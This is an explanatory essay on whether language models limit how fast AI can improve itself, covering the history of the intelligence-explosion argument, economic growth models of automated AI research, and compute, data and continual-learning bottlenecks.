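# Whether progress in language models limits how fast AI can improve itself

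## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that first learns to predict human writing, then learns to hold conversations, write computer code and carry out long tasks. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models, and the companies that build them now use each model to help build the next. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). People there still choose most of the goals.

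An AI laboratory can use its current model to help build the next one by having it write training code, run experiments and find faults. If the model does this better than its predecessor did, the next model may arrive sooner or be more capable, and it can then help build the one after. Researchers disagree widely about whether the models' ability limits how fast this series can improve, or whether the series could speed itself up or give way to another kind of AI whose progress doesn't depend on the earlier pace. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using the same words, especially "limit", to mean different things.

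### What "limit" can mean

A limit can be a ceiling on how capable language models ever become. In one possible future that Anthropic describes, more computing power and data never produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and capability levels off. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because no capability it measures has levelled off so far. That is fairly weak evidence, since progress up to now could look the same whether or not it later levels off.

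A limit can also mean a cap on how fast AI can improve itself while language models do the work. Anthropic ran into a small case of this when Claude was writing most of the code and human review became the slow step. The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a project needs 80 days of coding and 20 days of review, making the coding ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 28. Even instant coding would only cut it to 20 days, a fivefold speedup. Models could keep improving forever under such a cap, but not quickly, and the cap would lift if they learned to do the reviewing too.

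The limit might instead be a delay. Language models could stall until someone finds a different architecture (a different basic kind of learning algorithm), and the earlier speed of progress would not help predict the speed after that. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, expects something like this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doubts that language models will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, but he thinks another architecture eventually will.

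It is easy to slide from one of these meanings to another. Someone who shows that language models have a ceiling has not shown that AI has one, because if a better architecture exists, the ceiling amounts to a delay. How long a delay may depend on language models after all, since they could help to find their own replacement. (Byrnes expects them to help with that search in the way Google and other research tools already do, and not much more.)

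### Good's argument and the words that grew out of it

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He gave a better-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

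Good's conclusion requires a further assumption. A machine might design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor might manage a gain of 5 per cent, and the next 2.5 per cent, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but the series never gets more than about 21 per cent beyond its starting point. To rule this out, Good would have to assume that better machines are also better at improving machines, and by enough to prevent such a limit. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called one form of this assumption the proportionality thesis (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The thesis is that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

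According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised "recursive self-improvement" as the name for this process in texts of 2001 and 2008, and probably coined the term. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated Good's claim as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra thinking a mind gets back if it puts its thinking into making better minds.

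Since then the phrase has spread to very different things. A note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, distinguishes the current uses. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's piece, has used both a "maximalist" sense, the autonomous one, and a "prosaic" sense, in which AI laboratories merely become more productive at a compounding rate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found similar variety in the technical literature, where one family of "self-" words covers everything from a model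 that revises its own answer to a model that conducts AI research.

One person can therefore say that recursive self-improvement has begun, and another that it is still far off, even when they agree on the facts. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, the METR researchers who wrote the note, gave up on the phrase as a technical term. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other economists, separates four ideas that the phrase tends to blur.

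In a *feedback loop*, a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Nearly every technology has one, but most are weak. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which makes no practical difference.

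*Automation of research* means AI doing the work in place of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. Laboratories might still have people do automatable research because of regulation or because they are slow to change.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training compute (the computing power used to train a model). The condition about inputs matters because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That growth alone would have raised capability steeply, even if no model had written useful code.

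In the formal models, an *intelligence explosion* is growth that would reach infinity in finite time. For example, if ability doubles in twelve months, then again in six, then in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. No physical system could do this. Outside the formal models, people use the phrase more loosely for any very rapid and accelerating growth.

A laboratory could automate all of its research without accelerating progress, if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than the automated researchers improved. Progress could also accelerate while people still did part of the research.

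### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom put the contest between better researchers and harder problems into one relation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of improving

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". The relation is true by definition, and Benthall (2017) objects in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, with some justification, that Bostrom gives no units for measuring any of these quantities. The relation is still a good way to sort cases.

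If a system supplies its own research effort, so that doubling its ability doubles the effort, its growth depends on how the difficulty changes with each doubling. If the difficulty stays the same, the rate of improvement doubles, and ability grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. If the difficulty also doubles, the two changes cancel, and the system gains the same fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of its ability. If the difficulty halves, the rate quadruples, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability approaches infinity in a finite time.

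Benthall showed that growth is exponential when difficulty is constant and linear when difficulty rises in step with ability. He describes the exponential case as the intelligence explosion that Bostrom fears. Under the definitions of Cunningham and colleagues, it is not an explosion, because constant percentage growth, such as that of an economy growing by 3 per cent every year, is the exact boundary between fizzling out and accelerating. They have since expressed the question of whether effort outpaces difficulty as a condition whose parts one can try to measure.

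Bostrom's purpose was to ask about *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. (Other writers draw the line elsewhere. For the researcher Paul Christiano a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and that would still be a startling thing to live through.)

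Under Bostrom's relation, a fast takeoff can result from rising effort or from low difficulty. Human-level AI would attract money and staff, and beyond a point he calls the crossover, the system would do most of the work of improving itself, so each gain would add to the effort behind the next. Bostrom's example of low difficulty is a single missing insight that someone finds when everything else is already in place. A small team might then advance very far very quickly, without a great rise in effort or a feedback loop.

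One participant in the reading group doubted both routes. They objected that a last key insight "seems to rarely happen at a large scale", and that one could tell the same story about any project. They also thought extra effort was not enough, because interest in a project often grows without the project coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs to improve itself. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's defence of the book, points out that Bostrom offered his equations for illustration only and expected the assumption of constant difficulty to fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

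### How developers make a language model, and what "brain-like" means

A language model's ability to improve language models depends on how developers build it. They begin with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. The network receives passages of human text and predicts each next word or piece of a word. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more probable. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these help it predict what a person wrote next. This stage is *imitation learning*, in which the network learns to reproduce examples of human behaviour.

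The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a faulty program, and each attempt gets a score. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether the program passes its tests. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can in principle go beyond its human examples at this stage, because the score depends on how well an attempt works.

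Finally the developers fix the weights and release the model. The released model can respond to the text it is given and keep notes in files, but its work normally leaves the weights unchanged. An engineer who spends a month in an unfamiliar codebase learns it, while a language model that does the same ends the month with the same weights and its notes. It lacks what researchers call *continual learning*, which is lasting learning from experience during use. Today's models therefore help to improve the code, data and practice tasks that go into training, and the gain appears only after the laboratory trains again, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI would rewrite itself.

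A "brain-like" AI would learn using an algorithm that works on the same principles as the human brain's. Language models are neural networks, but that makes them only loosely similar to the brain. Byrnes believes that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, more or less runs one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and he stresses that nobody yet knows how it works. The term does not imply brain-shaped hardware, and he guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough. Nor does it mean a copy of a particular person's brain, which Bostrom treats separately as whole brain emulation. No brain-like AI exists, so claims about how fast it would improve rest on theory and on the example of the brain.

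### Four views

People who write about the speed of AI progress hold four main views. The *self-acceleration view* is that language models can produce a self-sustaining acceleration, because each generation adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. The *limit view* is that something holds the rate down, whether a shortage of inputs such as computing power, data and human judgment, or the nature of language models themselves. People who hold the *brain-like jump view* expect a different architecture to go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research, however fast language models were improving before it. The *continuity view* is that a new architecture may well arrive, but that it would continue from roughly where language models are, at a similar pace. Some people hold more than one of these views. Byrnes, for instance, believes that language models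 will stall but expects their replacement to keep improving.

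## The case that language models can accelerate their own improvement

People who hold the self-acceleration view think language models can speed up their own improvement without a new kind of AI. The models could keep well-known weaknesses, such as their lack of continual learning, as long as these don't stop them from finding better ways to train their successors. Each gain in ability would only have to raise research output enough to sustain the acceleration.

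The argument depends on how much is "sufficient", and economists have worked out an answer.

### The growth condition

Cunningham and colleagues build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation to track algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability. If a laboratory can now reach last year's level with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. In Jones's model, the pace of new improvements depends on the number of researchers and on A. A higher A can raise or lower that pace, because past discoveries give researchers better tools but also use up the easy improvements.

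Economists measure the strength of such an effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that a 1 per cent change in one input causes. If a 1 per cent rise in A lets the same number of researchers add to A 0.3 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.3. With a constant number of researchers, A can keep growing by the same percentage each year only if the elasticity is exactly 1, because the yearly additions must grow in proportion to A. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below 1, so steady growth has taken ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI have found the same when they count only this direct effect.

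Language models add a second route. A higher A yields a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model finds improvements faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of its two steps. For illustration, say that a 1 per cent rise in A raises capability, C, by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in C speeds up discovery by 1.8 per cent. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. With the direct effect of 0.3, the total is 1.2. In general:

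E = (direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new improvements)

Efficiency shows a self-sustaining acceleration if E is greater than 1. One can see why from the equation

dA/dt = k × A^E

where dA/dt is the amount that A gains per year at a given moment, and k sets the starting speed. Let A begin at 1 and let k be 1.1 a year, which means growth of about threefold a year at the start. The time that each tenfold gain takes then depends heavily on E:

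| E | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | Third tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

In the bottom row the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many tenfold gains fit into about four and a half years. Yet the three cases look much alike early on. After one year A has reached 2.7, 3.0 or 3.5, and measurements of AI progress are rough enough that an observer might not know which case they were in. (E needn't stay the same either. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to change as research runs into new obstacles, and they think that even a temporary period above 1 would be notable.)

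Capability has no natural unit, so the percentage size of a gain depends on the scale chosen, but this choice does not affect the growth of A. Stretching the scale for C so that every gain looks twice as large in percentage terms doubles the effect of A on C and halves the effect of C on research, so their product stays the same. Whether capability itself is accelerating does depend on the scale. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

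### Why full automation may not be enough

It is tempting to assume, as Good did, that progress must take off once machines do all of the research. Jones's model shows what is missing from this. In the version that Ord uses, the yearly additions to A are proportional to

L^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and get in each other's way. The exponent φ (phi) is the direct effect of A, and it is also below 1.

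Now suppose software does all the research. If A also measures how efficiently that software runs, the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to A. Replacing L with A makes the additions to A proportional to A^(λ+φ), so automation raises E from φ to λ + φ. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.2, then E is 0.8, and each tenfold gain in A takes longer than the last, even though no humans are involved. If λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.4, then E is 1.2, and each tenfold gain takes less time than the last.

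Automation could still make progress very fast even if the growth rate keeps falling. Suppose it made research ten times as fast overnight but left E at 0.8, a value at which growth slows over time. The first tenfold gain would take a little over three months, the second five months and the third eight, for a thousandfold gain in sixteen months.

The calculation includes only the number of automated researchers, not any increase in their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI could switch to raising its intelligence whenever that was more productive.

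However, AI may help with only some parts of the work, and by Amdahl's law the parts it doesn't help with would then limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues think such uneven help is very likely, and they expect "growth spurts" that stall until AI starts to improve the remaining parts. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half a chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making an existing model run faster, and less with new architectures, where testing takes many.

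The loop could also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the world, because models only have to improve at the tasks that raise A to keep it going. They might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slowly at work that is hard to grade. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They add that it might not stay narrow, because a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its own weights during use. That algorithm would replace the language model that found it, and the limits of language models would no longer determine how fast AI improves.

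### What the takeoff models estimate

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) presents an early formal model of takeoff. It covers all the main inputs to AI progress together, including chip research, growing spending on computing power, and AI that at first takes over only part of the work. Much of the later modelling focuses on whether software improvements (better algorithms, data and training methods) could set off an acceleration by themselves, with the stock of chips held fixed.

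In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) focus on software because improving it doesn't require building factories. They imagine an AI system that can handle the whole cycle of AI research, from choosing questions to training the next system. They argue that soon after such a system exists, a laboratory could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, and that this alone would greatly speed up research.

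To find out whether progress would then keep accelerating, they compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. In a period of steady progress, the first rate divided by the second, often written r, equals λ / (1 − φ), which is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1. When r is 1, each doubling of research effort has doubled software efficiency. Once the researchers are themselves software, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. If r is above 1, that doubled effort more than doubles efficiency again, and progress speeds up.

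Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so r is probably above 1. If so, the first systems able to automate AI development might create much more advanced ones within months, using the same chips, according to the Forethought summary of their paper.

The method is clever, but it asks a great deal of the data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the range ran from below 1 to above it, and they regard the available measures of both research effort and software progress as very imperfect. Since everything turns on which side of 1 the figure falls, an estimate this wide can keep an acceleration plausible but can't do much more. (Cunningham and colleagues,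 in a rough calibration of their own condition from 2026, put the loop as it now stands below the threshold.)

A process with r above 1 might still stop early. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60 per cent chance of an explosion that compresses more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of one that compresses more than ten years into the same period. A "year of progress" here means the recent yearly rate from software and computing power combined, so software alone would have to match the progress that both now produce.

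Their results depend on four main quantities, which the Davidson and Houlden paper estimates. Three correspond to parts of the growth equation. The initial speed-up from automation affects k, while the returns to research and the loss from many researchers working in parallel affect E. The fourth, and least certain, is the distance to the limits of software, where growth would stop. In a comment on the paper, one author said he had interviewed various people about how far efficiency might rise beyond that of the brain, and called the resulting estimates "especially speculative". He also accepted that the paper's simulations should have used a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

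The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has similar models. In the *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), by its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the rate at which AI improves also depends on how capable it already is. The group's later AI Futures Model adds a term for "research taste", or skill in choosing what to try, which a count of researchers leaves out. Automated researchers with better taste could make faster progress even if their number stayed the same.

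It is also unclear how much a larger number would help. The standard models allow for some waste when many researchers work at once, but they still imply that a laboratory with enough researchers could make progress as fast as it liked. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell calls this implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers it hired, because they would still have to devise, make and test changes, probably over several rounds. Any given set of tools limits how much people can do at once. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, raise this limit, but someone has to develop them.

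In Trammell's model, what happens after automation depends on how fast the maximum rises. If it rises at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Historical values of r come from a time when researchers were scarce, so we can't tell from them which of these will happen.

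Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, without each needing years of training, and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so replacing people with machines could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together. For now, the copies' similarity is also a handicap. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

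### Loops through revenue and chips

The arguments so far assume a fixed stock of chips, which makes the case for acceleration harder to make than it has to be, because the stock can grow as models improve. More capable models earn more money, which AI companies spend on chips and data to train still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues regard this loop as "self-evidently already occurring" within AI companies. It can work even if nobody discovers a better algorithm.

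Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips speeds up its own further improvement by 0.5 per cent and progress in the other by 0.6 per cent. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent needed for acceleration.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a network of research fields that help one another and an economy that funds them, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to AI trends, full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth to infinity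 in finite time. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economic side of the condition for explosive growth is that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

The result is striking because the share of automation outside software is small, but it comes from one simplified simulation. Davidson and colleagues say bottlenecks don't overturn it if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Much of the dispute between critics and supporters of the self-acceleration view is about whether AI will do so.

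Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. The arguments behind these numbers are qualitative. The loop most likely to sustain an acceleration, chip production, depends on factories that take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software one.

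### How long one trip round the loop takes

The equation dA/dt = k × A^E treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately helped with the next. In practice, much of the benefit arrives only after the laboratory has trained a new model, which can take months. Ord argues that this delay changes which kinds of explosion are possible.

Suppose that, in the earlier case with E at 1.2, improvements take effect only when a new model comes out, every six months. After four and a half years, the continuous version has raised A ten-billion-fold and is less than three weeks from infinity, while the version with six-month steps has raised A only about 270-fold. Growth in the stepped version still accelerates, from about 2.5-fold in the first year to more than fivefold in the last. But A can never reach infinity, because any finite period contains a limited number of steps and each adds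 a finite amount.

Ord calls the length of one step the *generation time*. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit before that date. Generation times that halve at every step shrink fast enough. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so growth doesn't reach infinity by any fixed date.

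The only other requirement is that the gains add up without bound. The gain per step doesn't have to increase, and it can even shrink if it does so slowly enough. But even enormous gains per step can't make up for generation times that fall too slowly. Under Ord's theorem, an infinite explosion therefore depends more on how quickly generation times fall than on how much each new system improves on the last.

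In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case that would meet both requirements. He imagined AI systems that do research to double the speed of computer chips and then run on the faster chips. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third half a year, so the speed would become infinite by the end of the fourth year. In reality, physical limits on chips and the time needed to manufacture each new generation would prevent this.

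Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve becomes infinite). Ord gives the example dA/dt = A × ln A. The percentage growth rate is ln A, which rises with A, yet A remains finite at every date. In continuous models, this is a narrow special case between exponential growth and growth that reaches a vertical asymptote, but with a fixed generation time it is the normal result of increasing returns.

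The objection is less damaging to the self-acceleration view than it may seem. Ord isn't sure that anyone who works with these models believes in literal infinity, and self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, requires only that the growth rate rise as A rises, which can happen with six-month steps. But the delay greatly affects how much progress occurs and how soon, as the gap between 270 and ten billion shows, so dates from a continuous model are somewhat suspect if its feedback loop includes long training runs.

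Ord's result also weakens any evidence gathered while AI is improving. An E above 1 over some period counts in favour of an explosion, but it can't establish that growth will run to infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 is faster than exponential, but it would never reach an asymptote even if the pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

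Some loops are already much shorter than six months. An AI agent can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method for the main training stage takes months to show results, and a replacement for today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the scaffold loops to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

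Eth and Davidson had already suggested a way around the problem of long training runs. Algorithmic progress reduces the computation that a training run requires, so each generation could take less time to train than the last. Ord agrees that growth would run to infinity if training times kept falling fast enough indefinitely, but he expects them to reach a minimum. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can also train an equally capable model in about half the time or a more capable one in the same time, but it can't fully do both. Faster chips would shorten training runs, but buying more chips wouldn't solve the problem. Trammell points out that later calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once without necessarily finishing any one of them sooner.

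Progress could be very fast even with a minimum generation time. Suppose that each generation doubles ability, and that generation times fall from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, and then stay at one month. Growth is faster than exponential for a little under two years. After that it is exponential, with ability doubling every month, or increasing 4,096-fold each year. Ord thinks a course like this is plausible, with exponential growth at a human pace, then a period of acceleration, then exponential growth at a machine pace, and finally a levelling off as ability approaches some ceiling. Even a one-off tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

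## The case that language models hold the rate down

In most takeoff models, research effort grows because there are more AI researchers, or better ones. Sceptics object in two ways. One objection is that extra researchers achieve little without chips for their experiments, large training runs and suitable data. The other is that language models may be bad at taking research beyond what people already know, because they learned most of what they know from human writing and stop learning when their developers release them. A different architecture would remove a weakness peculiar to language models, but a shortage of chips would slow any AI that needed them.

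### What extra researchers can do without extra chips

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it can't. Cars and drivers are complements for a taxi firm, because a firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from its hundredth driver.

The two inputs to AI research are thinking and *experimental compute*, the computing power a laboratory uses to test ideas. Thinking can replace some experiments, since a good researcher chooses better experiments and learns more from small ones. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to train a large model to test it.

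Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the trade-off between researchers and compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory minimising its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

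The table applies their formula, with equal weight on researchers and experimental compute, to a laboratory that adds many more researchers (human or artificial) but no more experimental compute.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | Research effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

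In the top row, no number of researchers can more than double the effort.

The growth condition depends on how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If they are substitutes (σ > 1), full automation still gives E = λ + φ. If σ = 1, the contribution from automated researchers shrinks in proportion to compute's weight in research. With λ at 0.8, φ at 0.4 and a weight of one half, E is 0.8 instead of 1.2, so growth slows instead of accelerating. If they are complements (σ < 1), extra researchers soon add nothing and E falls to φ. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

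### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and they looked at how strongly research compute per employee responded to that change.

Their baseline version treats computing power as the input, regardless of how large the experiments are. As compute got cheaper, the laboratories bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion through software alone remains possible.

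Their other version counts experiments close in size to the leading models of the day. A laboratory with ten times the compute and models ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers couldn't replace experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

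So the same data are consistent with an explosion or nearly rule it out, depending on what one counts. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe directly. They took a news report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The frontier version could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The categories may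 not match exactly, but such a large gap casts doubt on the one-third figure.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with DeepMind alone, without 2024, and with only the years from 2020, and the results of the two versions still conflicted in the same way. But one alternative way of pricing compute lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, slightly on the complements side.

There is a statistical reason to prefer the frontier version. If only the raw amount of compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should have left σ unchanged, but it changed σ drastically. However, the baseline has better data.

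Even in the frontier version, experiments on smaller models could ease the shortage of computing power. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. A fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether growth explodes, but AI researchers could keep easing the shortage if they kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

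### Training compute and data

A better algorithm also needs a training run large enough to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, and they illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further has no effect on capability until T grows. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would then accumulate algorithms they couldn't use. A more hopeful explanation of the same evidence is that researchers found methods suited to large runs because the runs kept getting larger. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different methods.

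Training compute may not keep growing at its past rate. Growth of fourfold a year multiplies it by about a thousand in five years, and chips don't get cheaper nearly that fast, so spending has to rise steeply too. Cunningham and colleagues mention electricity, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. Politics is another, and they cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

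Revenue from better models should keep the stock of chips growing, but only as fast as people can build factories and power stations. That makes this revenue a weaker reason to expect a sudden acceleration.

Data could run short too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They suspect that better filtering of the text for the first training stage gives a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning could go on improving for longer, but people have to make them. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how an engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, spends a week making one task to fix one failure that the company has seen in a leading model. If every new skill takes a week of an engineer's time, it is hard to see how progress could speed up very much.

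AI systems might take over the engineer's job, and Cunningham and colleagues think they could help design future tasks. This is easier to believe for programming and mathematics than for running a business. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier research that attributes most algorithmic progress to methods that let models learn more from the same amount of data. If that continues, a shortage of data may never become a serious limit.

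### Learning from people and learning on the job

Even with unlimited chips and data, language models might be poorly suited to AI research. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AI with a person's general abilities may come from deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) but not from language models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. In September 2026 the magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still didn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects the first such AI to combine deep learning with something else. That same month, according to *Expansión*, he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached human level. Karpathy, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, put human-level AI about a decade away.

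These are mostly opinions about how capable language models will eventually become. They give little information about how fast the models could improve before then, or how much they could speed up AI research in the meantime.

Byrnes (2026) makes a more exact argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, which distinguishes copying what an expert does from copying how the expert learned to do it. He defines "real" continual learning as learning that permanently changes the weights, builds new ideas on earlier ones, and can discover things that nobody has demonstrated. Examples include a person learning over a career and an AI program that starts with random weights and teaches itself to play a video game.

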